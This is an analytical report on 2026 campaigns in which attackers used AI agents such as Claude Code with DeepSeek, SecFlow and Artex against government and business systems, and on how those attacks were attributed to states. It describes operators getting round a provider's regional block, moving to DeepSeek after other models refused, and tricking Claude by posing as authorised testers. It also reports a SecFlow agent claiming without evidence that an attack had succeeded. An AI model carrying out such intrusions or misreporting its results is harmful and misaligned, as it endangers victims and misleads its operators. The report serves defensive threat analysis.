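Connecting Claude Code to DeepSeek was easy and well documented. Two months before the campaign, an April 2026 copy of DeepSeek's guide to using Claude Code recommended deepseek-v4-pro as the main model. Some of Hunt.io's wording also roughly fits a setup in which Claude Code was the client and DeepSeek-v4-pro was the model behind it. Hunt.io calls Claude Code the "execution engine" and DeepSeek-v4-pro the "underlying reasoning model".

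The servers' location is a weaker clue. Anthropic has officially blocked users in mainland China and Hong Kong since July 2024, according to All About Industries' *China Warns of "Backdoor" in Claude Code* (2026). The operators would therefore have needed a way around the block to reach Claude from their Hong Kong machines. That would not have been much of an obstacle to a determined group, since the operators of the September 2025 campaign also hid their location.

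Hunt.io calls the campaign's use of Claude Code and DeepSeek a "two-model split", and it has seen far more of the logs than it published. Other attackers have also used both companies' models. CrowdStrike examined servers that four other groups had left open after attacks between May and August, and found mostly versions of Claude, along with DeepSeek models, according to an October WIRED report cited in Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026). Hunt.io's *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026) describes a separate campaign in which the operator's software could switch between Claude and DeepSeek. One of the software's settings connected a Claude client to a DeepSeek model.

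To settle the question, investigators would need to know which company's server answered the requests, and the logs Hunt.io published don't show this. Even a Claude model's name in a log might not be enough, because DeepSeek's service answers requests for Claude Opus models with deepseek-v4-pro, according to the company's *Using the Anthropic API*. Customers may not know which model they are using either. Anthropic found criminals who sold discounted access to Claude but secretly passed the requests to a different model.

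The operators' servers may have contained full transcripts in June, which would be better evidence. Claude Code normally stores them on the user's machine for 30 days, according to Anthropic's documentation. The client's connection settings, or account records at either company, would be even more useful because they could show where the requests went.

The published description fits better with the campaign having used Claude Code only as a client for DeepSeek's model. Claude Code can do everything Hunt.io attributes to it while running on DeepSeek's model, so the findings can be explained without a second model. But this is an inference from a short description, and a few lines from the unpublished logs could disprove it.

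### What Anthropic could have seen

If the requests went to Claude, Anthropic might have been able to detect the campaign and close the accounts. If they went to DeepSeek's service, only DeepSeek had the conversations, and if the operators ran an open-weight DeepSeek model on their own server, neither company had them.

Even without the requests, Anthropic might have received usage data from Claude Code and the names of sites that its page-fetching tool checked against the blocklist. But Claude Code can start a separate scanner that contacts thousands of hosts without using that tool, so Anthropic could have missed all the scanning. Users can also turn off the blocklist check and the usage reporting, according to Anthropic's documentation.

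The operators' version of Claude Code, 2.1.165, probably also contained a hidden marker. *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers* (Schmalbach, 2026) reported the marker in versions 2.1.91 and 2.1.196. When a user directed the client to a server other than Anthropic's, the client compared the address with a list of Chinese companies, AI developers and resellers that included DeepSeek. It also checked whether the computer used a Chinese time zone, then recorded the results as small changes to the punctuation and date format in the text it sent to the model.

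Malwarebytes credits the discovery to an independent developer known as Thereallo. Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, confirmed that the marker was an experiment to catch unauthorised resellers and prevent distillation (training a model on another model's output). He said the company was about to remove it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China alleges that Claude Code contains backdoors, calls mechanism 'a serious threat'* (2026). On 8 July, Reuters reported that a cybersecurity platform run by China's industry ministry had called the mechanism a "backdoor" that could send users' location and identity to remote servers.

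If the client was connected directly to DeepSeek, the marker would not have exposed this campaign to Anthropic, because it would have gone to DeepSeek as part of the request. Anthropic would have seen the marker only if the operators used a relay that passed their requests on to Claude. Schmalbach did not capture live traffic and could not say how often relays did this.

Anthropic does not appear to have commented publicly on Hunt.io's July findings. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, a period that includes the campaign, but none of the report's hacking cases clearly matches. In the closest case, a Chinese-speaking team took records from a Southeast Asian government agency, but those records contained citizens' phone numbers and home addresses, whereas the Thai database listed government employees and their positions. The report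 presents only some of Anthropic's cases, so the campaign's absence does not show that Claude played no part.

### How the attribution became more certain in the retelling

Hunt.io calls the operators "suspected Chinese" but names no group and gives no level of confidence. It says the spread of targets, the cluster of servers in Hong Kong, and the Simplified Chinese in the code and notes are consistent with attackers based in China.

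Each of these clues can be explained without government involvement. The notes suggest that some of the operators read Chinese, but not whom they worked for, and anyone can rent a server in Hong Kong. The connection to TencShell adds a little evidence, but Cato Networks only suspected a link to China, the malware derives from an open-source program, and Hunt.io could not confirm that the Linux malware it recovered was a version of TencShell.

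The choice of targets is the best evidence of a state's interest. Afghan citizens' complaints are hard to sell, and Taiwanese drone makers and shipping companies would matter to China's military planners. But the operators also attacked payment companies, which is more typical of criminals. A contractor might work for the government and steal on the side. An operator's language doesn't establish loyalty, since the Chinese-speaking operator of a separate campaign that Hunt.io reported in September broke into a district government's systems in Beijing.

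Some retellings dropped this caution without adding evidence about who the operators were. Gurucul's *Suspected Chinese Operators Target Government and Financial Systems in Four Countries* (2026) kept it, but Paganini's *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2026), published the next day, referred simply to "Chinese actors". SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) repeated this third-hand, citing Paganini's outlet. Cyber Security News' *Chinese Hackers Embed Claude Code and DeepSeek in AI-Powered Government Cyberattacks* (2026) referred to "state-sponsored operations", and Deepwatch stated its attribution with high confidence.

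| Account | Description of the operators | Other differences from Hunt.io's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt.io, July 2026 | Suspected Chinese, no group named | Original report |
| Gurucul | Suspected China-linked | Shortens "session persistence" to "persistence" |
| Paganini | Chinese | Calls Claude Code a model; turns account data into credentials |
| SC Media | Chinese | Also turns account data into credentials |
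| Cyber Security News | China-linked and state-sponsored | Calls Claude Code a large language model |
| Deepwatch | Suspected Chinese state-sponsored, with high confidence | Adds that the operators deceived Claude |

In security work, "persistence" usually means keeping access to a victim's network, but "session persistence" here seems to refer to Claude Code saving its work so that it could continue later. A reader of the shorter version might conclude that Claude Code was maintaining access to government systems.

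Deepwatch's wording is also contradictory, since it attributes the campaign "with high confidence" to operators whom it still calls "suspected". It names Hunt.io's report as its source material and lists Anthropic's report on the September 2025 campaign among its additional sources. Anthropic claimed high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored that earlier campaign, and described operators who posed as authorised security testers. Deepwatch writes that the 2026 operators tricked Claude in the same way, which Hunt.io does not report. Deepwatch may have carried over both the high confidence and the account of the deception from the earlier campaign. If the 2026 operators did trick Claude, that would show that a Claude model had taken part.

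The reported number of government victims also grew, and the confusion began with Hunt.io's own report. Its key findings list Taiwan among the countries where the operators exploited government systems, but its detailed account describes only the two companies there. Rankiteo's *Government of Taiwan, Government of Thailand and Government of Afghanistan* (2026) then named Taiwan's government as a victim. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek to Breach Government Systems*, a forum post by the user Kid, linked to the report under a headline that claimed breaches in four countries. This was probably Hunt.io's original headline. The current one uses "Target" instead of "Breach", which is more accurate because the detailed account supports government breaches in only two countries.

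All these accounts depend on Hunt.io's investigation, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Hunt.io itself became more cautious when it mentioned the July case again in September, describing the culprit only as "a Chinese-speaking operator".

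## Similar operations with no proven state sponsor

In 2026, investigators described four other operations in which attackers used AI agents. They tied none of the operators to a government, although two operators wrote in Chinese and one in Russian, and attackers broke into government systems in two of the operations. These cases help show what a state sponsor adds to an operation and which clues can still reveal one.

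### The operator in Zhuhai

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, learned of the first operation because the attacker's agent exposed it. The operator had told the agent over Telegram to start a file server, and the agent put the operator's whole home folder on the internet, including scripts, target lists and the agent's session logs.

The agent consisted of a DeepSeek model and Hermes Agent, an open-source scaffold. The operator had connected it to FOFA, a search engine for systems reachable from the internet. Unit 42 reconstructed one session, from 7 May 2026, and found no instructions from the operator after the initial task.

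The agent began with a recently disclosed flaw in one program. It found 84 installations, failed to break into any and judged the program not worth pursuing. It then compared how widely 10 kinds of product were used, looked for published attack code and settled on a popular program for automating office tasks. FOFA listed 647,017 installations worldwide, and the agent concentrated on those in China.

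| Step in the run | Systems | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Listed in China | 25,209 | |
| Sampled | about 100 | 0.4% |
| Probed | about 40 | 40% |
| Running a vulnerable version | 3 | 7.5% |
| Compromised | 0 | 0% |

None of the three vulnerable systems was set up the way the attack required. The agent scanned more than 50 remaining systems without finding a suitable one, and the recovered log ends there.

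Unit 42 concluded that the operator had a working "end-to-end" capability and that the attacks narrowly failed. The log supports part of this. The agent gave up on a poor target, chose a better one and found attack code for it, which an ordinary scanning script could not have done. But it never got into a system, so the run doesn't show how well it would have handled lateral movement or exfiltration.

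The sample was also too small to show how dangerous a longer run would have been. If one in a thousand listed systems had been vulnerable to the attack, there would have been about 25 of them in China, and a random sample of 100 would have had a 90% chance of missing them all. Unit 42 estimated that the agent did hundreds of hours of manual analysis in minutes. That estimate seems high for a run that probed about 40 systems, since a conventional scanner can check 40 version numbers just as quickly.

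The same person had more success without the agent. In attacks that Unit 42 classed as manual, the operator took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 systems. The operator directed these attacks, although they also used scanning scripts. The agent and the operator attacked different products through different flaws, so the difference in results does not prove that the operator was the better hacker.

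The operator had also tried other models. Claude Code's history on the server held only 10 entries, nearly all of them connection tests. Alibaba's coding tool, Qwen Code, had run twice. The operator also appears to have used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, in folders of attack code, but Unit 42 recovered no conversations.

OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked requests that broke its rules. When the attempts continued, and before Unit 42 had shared any findings, OpenAI's systems flagged and disabled an account that the company believes was linked to the campaign, but the operator still had DeepSeek's model.

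Unit 42 thinks such refusals probably led the operator to choose DeepSeek as the most permissive option. The operator may also have chosen DeepSeek for convenience, since they connected to it directly but reached Codex and Claude Code through another company's relay.

Unit 42 places the operator in Zhuhai, in southern China, based on activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. The operator maintains a tool there that collects news of serious software flaws. Unit 42 describes the operator as an opportunist who claims to be a security researcher, and reports no link to a state. The automated attacks targeted Chinese systems of all kinds, which would be unusual for a Chinese intelligence service.

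One of the manual attacks looks different. The operator attacked a government body in Malaysia over several days, refined the method and later hid behind a proxy. An investigator who knew only about that attack and the operator's language might have suspected a Chinese state group. Anthropic based its public case for linking the Vietnam campaign to China on the same kinds of clue: methods, language and Southeast Asian targets.

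### Chinese government victims

An incomplete list of victims could have misled investigators in the second case as well. Hunt.io's *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* began with one open folder, copied on 24 July 2026. Hunt.io first assessed that the operator mainly targeted government systems in Taiwan and Indonesia. The folder held an attack script aimed at the historical archives of the Kuomintang, one of Taiwan's main political parties, and a program for controlling a backdoor on an address belonging to Indonesia's foreign ministry.

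Hunt.io followed a proxy address in the attack script to four more open folders. The most serious break-in was at the government of Fengtai, a district of Beijing. The intruder ran commands on its servers, collected password data and took 822 staff account records, along with documents that included patient information. The intruder also created an account with high privileges, which could have kept access open even if the government had removed the other backdoors.

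Hunt.io also confirmed compromises of a Chinese education company's AI platform and a university's campus-card system. It did not confirm break-ins at other targets, including the Kuomintang archives, the Indonesian ministry, Vietnamese businesses and an Afghan telecoms operator. The confirmed victims therefore appear to have been in mainland China, but the foreign targets look more like those of a Chinese intelligence service.

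The Beijing break-in makes Chinese state sponsorship less likely but does not rule it out. A contractor might spy abroad for the government and steal at home for profit, or one part of the state might investigate another. The operator could also be a criminal or work for a different government. An authorised security test might explain the attacks on some of the Chinese victims, but is unlikely to explain those on a Taiwanese party and a foreign ministry.

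Hunt.io's July report about Claude Code and DeepSeek drew on files from only two servers in that campaign, and the best evidence of a state's interest was the choice of targets. More files might have strengthened that evidence or, as in this case, revealed victims that made a state sponsor seem unlikely.

The operator's scaffold, SecFlow, divided attacks among specialised agents that could run on Claude, Qwen or DeepSeek models. The agents shared files, which let them build on each other's discoveries but also let a mistake spread. One agent reported without evidence that an attack had worked, and SecFlow carried the claim into later tasks. More than 27 follow-up tests failed, yet SecFlow kept assigning agents to install backdoors through an opening that apparently did not exist.

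SecFlow's written rules required reproducible results before an agent could accept a finding. Anthropic never established whether false successes spread through GTG-1002's framework, but SecFlow shows that they can spread even in a scaffold with rules against them.

### exploit_agent

On 16 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a scaffold called exploit_agent in a new edition of its tracker, *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. The scaffold was on an exposed server and connected to several models, some hosted by major providers and others run locally. According to *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026), the scaffold compared the code of popular web applications before and after security fixes, worked out the flaw from the differences, then wrote and launched an attack.

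A security fix protects only those who install it, but it also hints at where the weakness was. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that Google thinks attackers may find it more efficient to have models study these fixes than to search for unknown flaws, because a fix leaves them much less code to examine. An attacker who can do this within hours of a release can reach many systems before their owners update them.

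Accounts differ on how much exploit_agent did without people. Otto describes Google's finding as the first cyberattack run entirely by AI, with no human involved at any stage. The sentence he quotes from Google refers only to tools that "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation", which means finding a flaw and using it to get in. That does not necessarily include choosing victims, searching their systems or stealing data.

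The server also held stolen data, along with scripts for guessing passwords, exploring networks and installing backdoors. These files show that the operator had real victims, but the operator could have run the scripts by hand, and the data may have come from other attacks. In the configuration file, exploit_agent was labelled a "pilot", which suggests that the operator was still testing it.

Even on the narrower reading, exploit_agent launched its attacks automatically, whereas in GTG-1002's September 2025 campaign, operators decided whether Claude should use a flaw to enter a network. An operator with no proven sponsor had therefore automated a decision that a group Anthropic links to the Chinese state had left to people. This may be because a criminal caught attacking a French entertainment website has far less to lose than a spy agency discovered in a foreign ministry.

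Google named no group or state. It identified the operators as Russian speakers from Russian comments in the code, including an instruction to enter access keys in the file and "not in the chat". That sounds like a coding assistant's note to its user. If a model wrote it, the Russian still probably reflects the language the operator worked in, but the comment is not a sample of the operator's own writing.

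The targets don't show whether a state sponsored the operation either. Victim data suggested that the attackers were interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. French media might interest the Russian government, but another script on the server removed backdoors left by rival attackers. Criminals competing for the same poorly protected websites have an obvious reason to do that, although a state group might also want sole access to a victim.

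### CyberStrikeAI in Japan

In October 2026, after a series of data leaks from Japanese organisations' websites, Trend Micro's *ARTEXだけではない* (2026) ("Not only ARTEX", referring to another open-source attack framework) examined three sets of attack servers aimed at Japan. The three operators gave AI very different amounts of work, according to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026).

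The most automated operation used CyberStrikeAI, an open-source penetration-testing tool, with 44 agents. The agents handled every stage from reconnaissance to exfiltration and created login pages in Japanese. In a short period in October, the platform tested at least 19 organisations for weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan, and wrote a report on each in the same format. The agents did not necessarily break into all 19.

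A person led the second operation, using a model to help with planning and to write tools. Over 24 days in August and September, the operator targeted companies' AI systems, apparently to get computing power cheaply, and stole land records, passwords and email data from a mapping server. Google suspects that the Chinese group UNC6508 also ran a model on its victims' computers, so taking AI capacity from victims is not a reliable sign of either crime or espionage.

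The third operator, a person or team, used AI only to develop tools and scripts. It ran at least six campaigns between January and October, and the researchers judged it to be experienced, with well-established working methods. It was the most persistent of the three operators but automated the least, so the degree of automation was not a reliable sign of an attacker's capability or government backing.

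The researchers found no evidence that the three operations shared an operator. They also did not know which models the operations used, so they could not have asked the right provider for account records. The CyberStrikeAI operator had also targeted organisations in Taiwan and Hong Kong, but those locations do little to identify someone who uses a free tool.

### Imitating state groups in a laboratory

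Technique has always been one of the main clues to who carried out a cyberattack. Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that develops AI for cybersecurity, tested how easily AI agents could copy an attacker's technique. Balassone and colleagues ran the 20 trials in June 2026 or earlier on two practice networks. One represented a technology company with about 20 machines, and the other a healthcare provider and a government agency with about 15 machines between them.

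The researchers used MITRE ATT&CK's public profiles to instruct Claude Opus 4.6 to act like one of five groups: the Russian groups APT28, APT29 and APT44, the Chinese group APT41, or North Korea's Lazarus. A second AI system defended the network. It was also Opus 4.6 in half the trials, and a smaller model made by Alias Robotics in the other half. The defender had 30 minutes to prepare, and then the attacker had about five and a half hours.

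Every attacker took over between two and 12 machines on the company network, although the one that took only two got no further than the firewalls. On the other network, whose parts were better separated, nine of the ten attackers took over none, and the tenth took over two only after the defender's session had ended. Success depended on the network's layout, whichever group the agent was imitating.

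The agents' techniques were similar too. All 20 attacks began with scanning, checks for running services and password guessing. In eight of the ten trials on the company network, the attacker also took over the defenders' software for managing computers and used it to send commands. Agents imitating all five groups did this, although no group's profile included it, and an investigator might have mistaken it for the signature of a single group.

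Some differences appeared later in the attacks. The share of the agents' techniques that matched their assigned profile ranged from 55% for Lazarus (21 of 38) to 80% for APT29 (33 of 41). But a match with one profile distinguishes a group only if the other profiles match less well. The agents also used only 4% to 34% of the techniques in each group's profile that were possible on the practice networks.

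Balassone and colleagues argue from these results that the imitations were good enough to pass for the real groups, which would lead investigators to blame the wrong state. They also argue that the agents' behaviour was so generic that it bore little resemblance to those groups, which would leave investigators unable to name anyone. These conclusions are hard to reconcile, and the experiment better supports the second, at least for the early stages, where every attack looked the same.

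Even that result may depend on the setup, because all the main trials used one attacking model and one scaffold, and agents built differently might behave less alike. The researchers got comparable profile matches for APT28 and APT29 with a separate scaffold and network, but they have not repeated the test for the other three groups. A language model also drafted the lists of techniques from the logs, though a person checked them.

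### Which clues can still identify a state

Shared tools had already made it harder to attribute attacks by technique, and freely available scaffolds make it harder still, because recognising one narrows the list of suspects very little. According to Markovic, Google saw criminals and suspected Chinese spies experimenting with the same kinds of open-source attack framework. The Straits Times reports in *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026) that the investigation found about 1,000 servers suspected of being used for AI-driven attacks since October 2026. Most hosted tools such as Artex.

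Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, found that agents leave distinctive traces even when they use standard tools. These traces can help defenders notice an automated attack and recognise the scaffold behind it. They are less useful for identifying the operator, because a state agency and an amateur using the same scaffold may leave the same traces.

An attack's speed and scale are no longer good signs that a state is behind it. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a financially motivated attacker who used AI agents to plan and carry out a mass theft of passwords in under six hours. ITPro notes that this speed and scale usually suggest a larger group with more resources.

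Language can still help identify an attacker, but how much it helps depends on who was meant to read the text. CyberStrikeAI's Japanese login pages are no evidence of who operates it, because models can write fluently in a language the operator does not speak. Private notes are better evidence because an attacker has less reason to disguise them, although a careful attacker could plant false ones.

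A server's location is weak evidence of who rented it. Unit 42 had better evidence because it used the operator's long-term public activity, which pointed to a city rather than a data centre. But knowing the city was not enough to identify the operator's employer. For that, investigators would need evidence of payments, orders, personal connections or communications with officials, which attack servers rarely contain.

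TrendAI Research's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) argues that states' broader objectives remain visible even as groups share more tools and infrastructure, according to IT Brief UK. But recognizing those objectives depends on seeing enough of the campaign, as the case of the two Chinese-speaking operators shows. The attacks in Malaysia alone, or those in Taiwan and Indonesia alone, could have suggested a Chinese state interest, which the attacks inside China made less likely.

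What attackers do after a break-in may reveal more about who is behind it than how they got in. Google found that current attack frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch. That suits someone who wants passwords or data quickly, but not an intelligence service that wants to read a ministry's mail for years. UNC6508 kept its access to some research networks for more than a year, and Anthropic believes GTG-1002 handed its access to other teams for longer-term operations. Long, quiet access to information that is hard to sell is still better evidence of state involvement than the use of an AI agent. A fast, noisy attack does not rule out a state, since the first stage of a spying operation can look like any other break-in.

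## Artex and the 2026 breaches of US agencies

In November 2026, journalists reported break-ins at a system that the CIA and other agencies use to analyse public information, an FBI crime database, and internal systems at the US Department of Agriculture. By 4 December, US officials thought hackers tied to China were most likely responsible and had used Artex, a free scaffold that a Chinese engineer had published in July. If so, the hackers did not have to build their own framework, whereas GTG-1002 had built one a year earlier. The officials have released little evidence, and they seem surer about the intelligence system than about the other two.

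### How Artex works

Artex has no model of its own, so each user must connect one. The user describes a target and a goal in ordinary language. Artex's "planner" and "worker" agents then break the attack into steps, choose tools for each step and report to the user, according to Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Says Chinese and North Korean State Hackers Are Now Running AI*.

GTG-1002's framework divided its work similarly, but Artex was free to download. The FBI warned in a 13 November alert that people with minimal technical expertise could use Artex to attack several targets at once. The agency said the tool could automate many stages of an intrusion, from reconnaissance to exfiltration, as reported by Greig (2026) in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*.

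Artex relies on familiar attacks. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike says in ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026) that such tools do what human hackers would do, but faster and against more targets. Constantin (2026) reports in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* that Artex runs common penetration-testing tools and typically tries known attacks on systems whose owners have not installed the available fixes. It is less inventive in this respect than exploit_agent, which worked out attacks from the fixes themselves. The FBI found that Artex was good at locating systems that get less attention from security staff, such as supplier portals, employee applications and old services left running.

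Microsoft investigated a Chinese group that used Artex and found that in several cases the group gained privileged access, roughly an administrator's level of control, less than three hours after first targeting an organisation (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*). This is the best-known figure for Artex's speed. The FBI alert repeated it and news reports then credited it to the FBI, but *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (YAC News, 2026) traces it to Microsoft.

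The three-hour figure also covers only successful attacks, and most of the group's attempts failed. Nobody has published how long a typical attempt takes or how often attempts succeed. In Anthropic's example from 2025, Claude took one to four hours to break in, so Artex may not be much faster than the software one state-linked group already had. The bigger change is that more people can use such software.

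Artex is fast partly because it makes no effort to hide. *Microsoft: China’s Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex* (Greig, 2026) reports Microsoft's finding that Artex sends many kinds of request in a short time, then retries variations or moves to the next stage. Operators can change the internet address and other details that simple filters look for, but the burst of activity remains. "You can move very, very fast, but you're trading off on stealth," said Joe Lin, chief executive of the American offensive hacking company Twenty, as quoted by Constantin. Lin added that users also give up depth, probably meaning that they attack more targets instead of spending weeks learning how one network works.

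Noise helps defenders only if they react in time. An alarm at midnight is of little use if an intruder has administrator access by 3 a.m. and nobody reads the alarm until 9 a.m. Amazon executives also warned that attackers using such tools can blend in, even when the tools leave recognisable traces (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time*).

### How it spread

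A developer using the name Autumn-27 published Artex on the code-sharing site GitHub on 26 July 2026. The Wall Street Journal later identified the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese security engineer. The account had already published a popular tool for listing an organisation's exposed systems.

Misuse began almost immediately, and by August at the latest according to the FBI. The Chinese group that Microsoft investigated used Artex to break into organisations from September. American officials and security experts describe Artex as a defensive tool that hackers adapted. Artex is a penetration-testing tool, and it is unclear how much hackers needed to adapt it.

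On 8 October, after attacks in several countries, the developer posted a statement denying any connection with them. The developer said that Artex was for learning, research and authorised testing, and that the project would receive no more updates and would become closed source. The public code disappeared from GitHub at about the same time.

By then many people had copies. YAC News reports that the security company ReversingLabs examined 184 samples and sorted them into 11 families built on the same core. Some had new names, and some were disguised with innocent-looking page titles. One developer had translated the Chinese interface into English, another promised to keep maintaining the code, and at least one Chinese company was selling access to a version of it.

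Google Threat Intelligence Group published its warning on 30 October, three weeks after the withdrawal, and included advice on defending against Artex and similar frameworks. In its November tracker, it described attackers increasingly moving from simple prompting to autonomous frameworks with several agents.

Those attackers had other options. Artex's documentation cited Cairn, another Chinese-developed tool, as a design reference, and PentAGI is a similar open-source scaffold. Google had already seen a suspected Chinese group use Hexstrike and Strix, and had stopped another from building its own framework with Gemini. If Artex had become unavailable in October, a capable group could have switched to one of these tools or written a replacement.

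In its alert, the FBI cited a count by Censys, a company that scans the internet, of more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed to the public internet. The count does not measure the number of attackers, because some panels may have belonged to legitimate testers or researchers, and one operator could run several. Censys also could not see installations behind firewalls, so the total number of installations was probably higher.

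Someone hid a backdoor in a ready-to-run copy of Artex, which users downloaded about 9,000 times. In early November, 62 of the installations visible online were running that copy, according to a Cloud Security Alliance note described by YAC News. The backdoor let outsiders control the computer, so they could in principle have launched attacks that investigators would trace to the wrong person. The note found no public report of anyone using the backdoor.

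### Who used it, and with which models

Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (25 November 2026) names six groups that had used Artex, including hackers working for two governments and at least one group that was after money.

| Group | Microsoft's description |
|---|---|
| Storm-0940 | Aligned with the Chinese government |
| Salt Typhoon | Chinese, state-backed |
| Crystal Typhoon | Chinese, state-backed |
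| Onyx Sleet | North Korean |
| Pearl Sleet | North Korean |
| Storm-3358 | Financially motivated |

Storm-0940 was the group behind the three-hour break-ins. Its victims included organisations in government, defence and energy. It also compromised a cloud backup service run by ConnectWise, whose software other businesses use to manage their computers. This led to attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 customer accounts. These attempts may not have succeeded, so the figure is not a count of victims.

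Storm-3358 began using Artex against financial companies in October, according to Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026). Faisal later listed the group among those linked to China, under a headline about state hackers. The group may well be Chinese, but Microsoft described its motive as financial.

US agencies blame Salt Typhoon, the most formidable group on the list, for breaking into at least nine telecoms companies in 2024, two years before Artex existed. Microsoft wrote that the six groups used Artex to speed up work they were already doing, which included reconnaissance and attacks on web applications, passwords and other credentials. A group like Salt Typhoon was already dangerous without Artex, so the FBI's concern about people with minimal skills applies to other users, who could gain ability as well as speed from the scaffold.

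Users can connect Artex to almost any model, including Claude and GPT. The FBI reported that Chinese models were the most common on the attackers' installations it had information about, and that DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. It attributed this to their ability, their low cost and the lack of visible safeguards against requests presented as penetration testing.

Some attackers did not pay for their models. According to Greig, Amazon described China-linked groups that used Artex to steal credentials for AI services, then used those credentials to run the models that searched for more. The victims could therefore end up paying some of Artex's running costs.

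Which model the hackers used against the US agencies is not public. The FBI's overall findings make DeepSeek a reasonable guess, but a group attacking the CIA may choose its tools differently from a typical Artex user.

### The three breaches

#### The intelligence system

The New York Times reported on 24 November that a breach had affected the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps. The hackers entered a system for analysing open-source intelligence, meaning public or commercially available material such as social media posts and satellite images. The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026) reprints the full New York Times article.

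The breach exposed some unclassified information, but the newspaper's sources could not say exactly what. Starks (2026), in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, separately confirmed the breach and quoted a source who said it did not involve classified networks or information. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*, cited one person who also confirmed the breach and a second who said the agencies had resolved the disruption. An official quoted in KIRO 7's *Hackers breach CIA’s unclassified computer system* (2026) said the breach had not disrupted critical capabilities or classified systems.

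Unclassified material can still be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told Starks that the most valuable thing was seeing how the agencies used it. Analysts' searches could reveal which countries, companies or people they were watching, and what they had missed. Nobody has said publicly whether the hackers saw any searches.

Bernstein also said that such systems are hard to protect because they have to stay open to the public internet. A tool that scans for exposed systems could plausibly find them. The hackers may have set out to spy on the CIA, or they may have scanned many government addresses and broken into whichever systems they could.

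#### The FBI's crime database

The National Crime Information Center (NCIC) is a database that federal, state and local police use to share information about wanted people, missing people and registered sex offenders, among others. Sources told CNN and the Associated Press that hackers attacked it on Thursday 19 November (Greig, 2026, *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center*).

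Two days later, it was still unclear who was responsible, according to *Latest hack of FBI puts personal records at risk* (Sabin, 2026). *FBI probes second cyberattack in months as hackers breach key crime database* (Cirrone and Spunt, 2026) reported that the FBI was trying to find out how the hackers had got in, and that sources could not say what information the hackers had compromised. President Trump appeared to confirm the breach in an interview on 21 November, calling it "not good". He also suggested that it might expose investigative files about him, but no evidence has emerged that it did.

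This was the FBI's second reported breach in three months. In September, a criminal group called ShinyHunters broke into the bureau's jobs website and said it had stolen details of almost every agent. Police arrested several people over the September breach, which reports have not linked to Artex or China.

#### The Department of Agriculture

Less is known about this incident than about the others. An employee told The New York Times that the department discovered it in the same week as the NCIC attack and took some internal applications offline as a result. The newspaper's November article did not say that the hackers had stolen anything, and it mentioned Artex and China only in connection with the intelligence system.

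### From a suspicion to "most likely"

The Times reported on 4 December that officials had become more confident about China's role. The table shows how the public position changed over ten days.

| System | By 24 November | On 4 December | What the hackers took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence system | Culprit unknown, early signs pointed to China; some sources believed the hackers used Artex | Most likely hackers tied to China, using Artex | Some unclassified information exposed, details not public |
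| NCIC | Culprit not public | Likely China-linked hackers using Artex, according to some officials and experts | Not public |
| Department of Agriculture | Culprit not public | Likely China-linked hackers using Artex, according to some officials and experts | Not public |

"Most likely" expresses probability, not high confidence in ODNI's sense. The officials' remarks to the newspaper were also not a formal government attribution, which might have named a group or an agency. "Tied to China" does not specify who employed the hackers. A Reuters summary in AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) names no group.

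In November, two sources listed the use of Artex among the early signs that pointed to China. Its developer is Chinese, its original interface is in Chinese, and both Microsoft and Amazon found groups linked to China among its users. But the use of Artex is weak evidence on its own, because North Korean groups and thieves also had it and anyone could download it.

As a hypothetical example, suppose investigators began with a 50% probability that a Chinese state group was responsible. If such groups used Artex in 30% of their break-ins and everyone else used it in 20% of theirs, finding Artex would raise that probability only to 60%. Without other evidence, the difference in use would have to be much larger to justify "most likely".

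Officials may have evidence beyond the name of the tool. SpyCloud, a Texas security company, gave the newspaper research from a server that the hackers appeared to rent, according to Constantin. Files on such a server could be much stronger evidence than the tool's name. Intelligence agencies can also draw on intercepted communications and sources inside foreign governments, which they would have good reasons not to discuss.

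Dakota Cary, who studies Chinese hacking at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told the newspaper that China's hackers are often among the first to use a better tool. This makes it more plausible that they adopted Artex quickly, but it is much weaker evidence of who was responsible in a particular case, because criminals also adopted the tool quickly.

The choice of targets helps more in telling a state from a criminal, at least for the intelligence system. Records of what CIA analysts read would be hard for an ordinary criminal to sell but useful to almost any rival government, including Russia's or Iran's. NCIC is more ambiguous, because a spy service could use it to check whether American police were seeking one of its people, and a criminal could do the same for himself or a friend.

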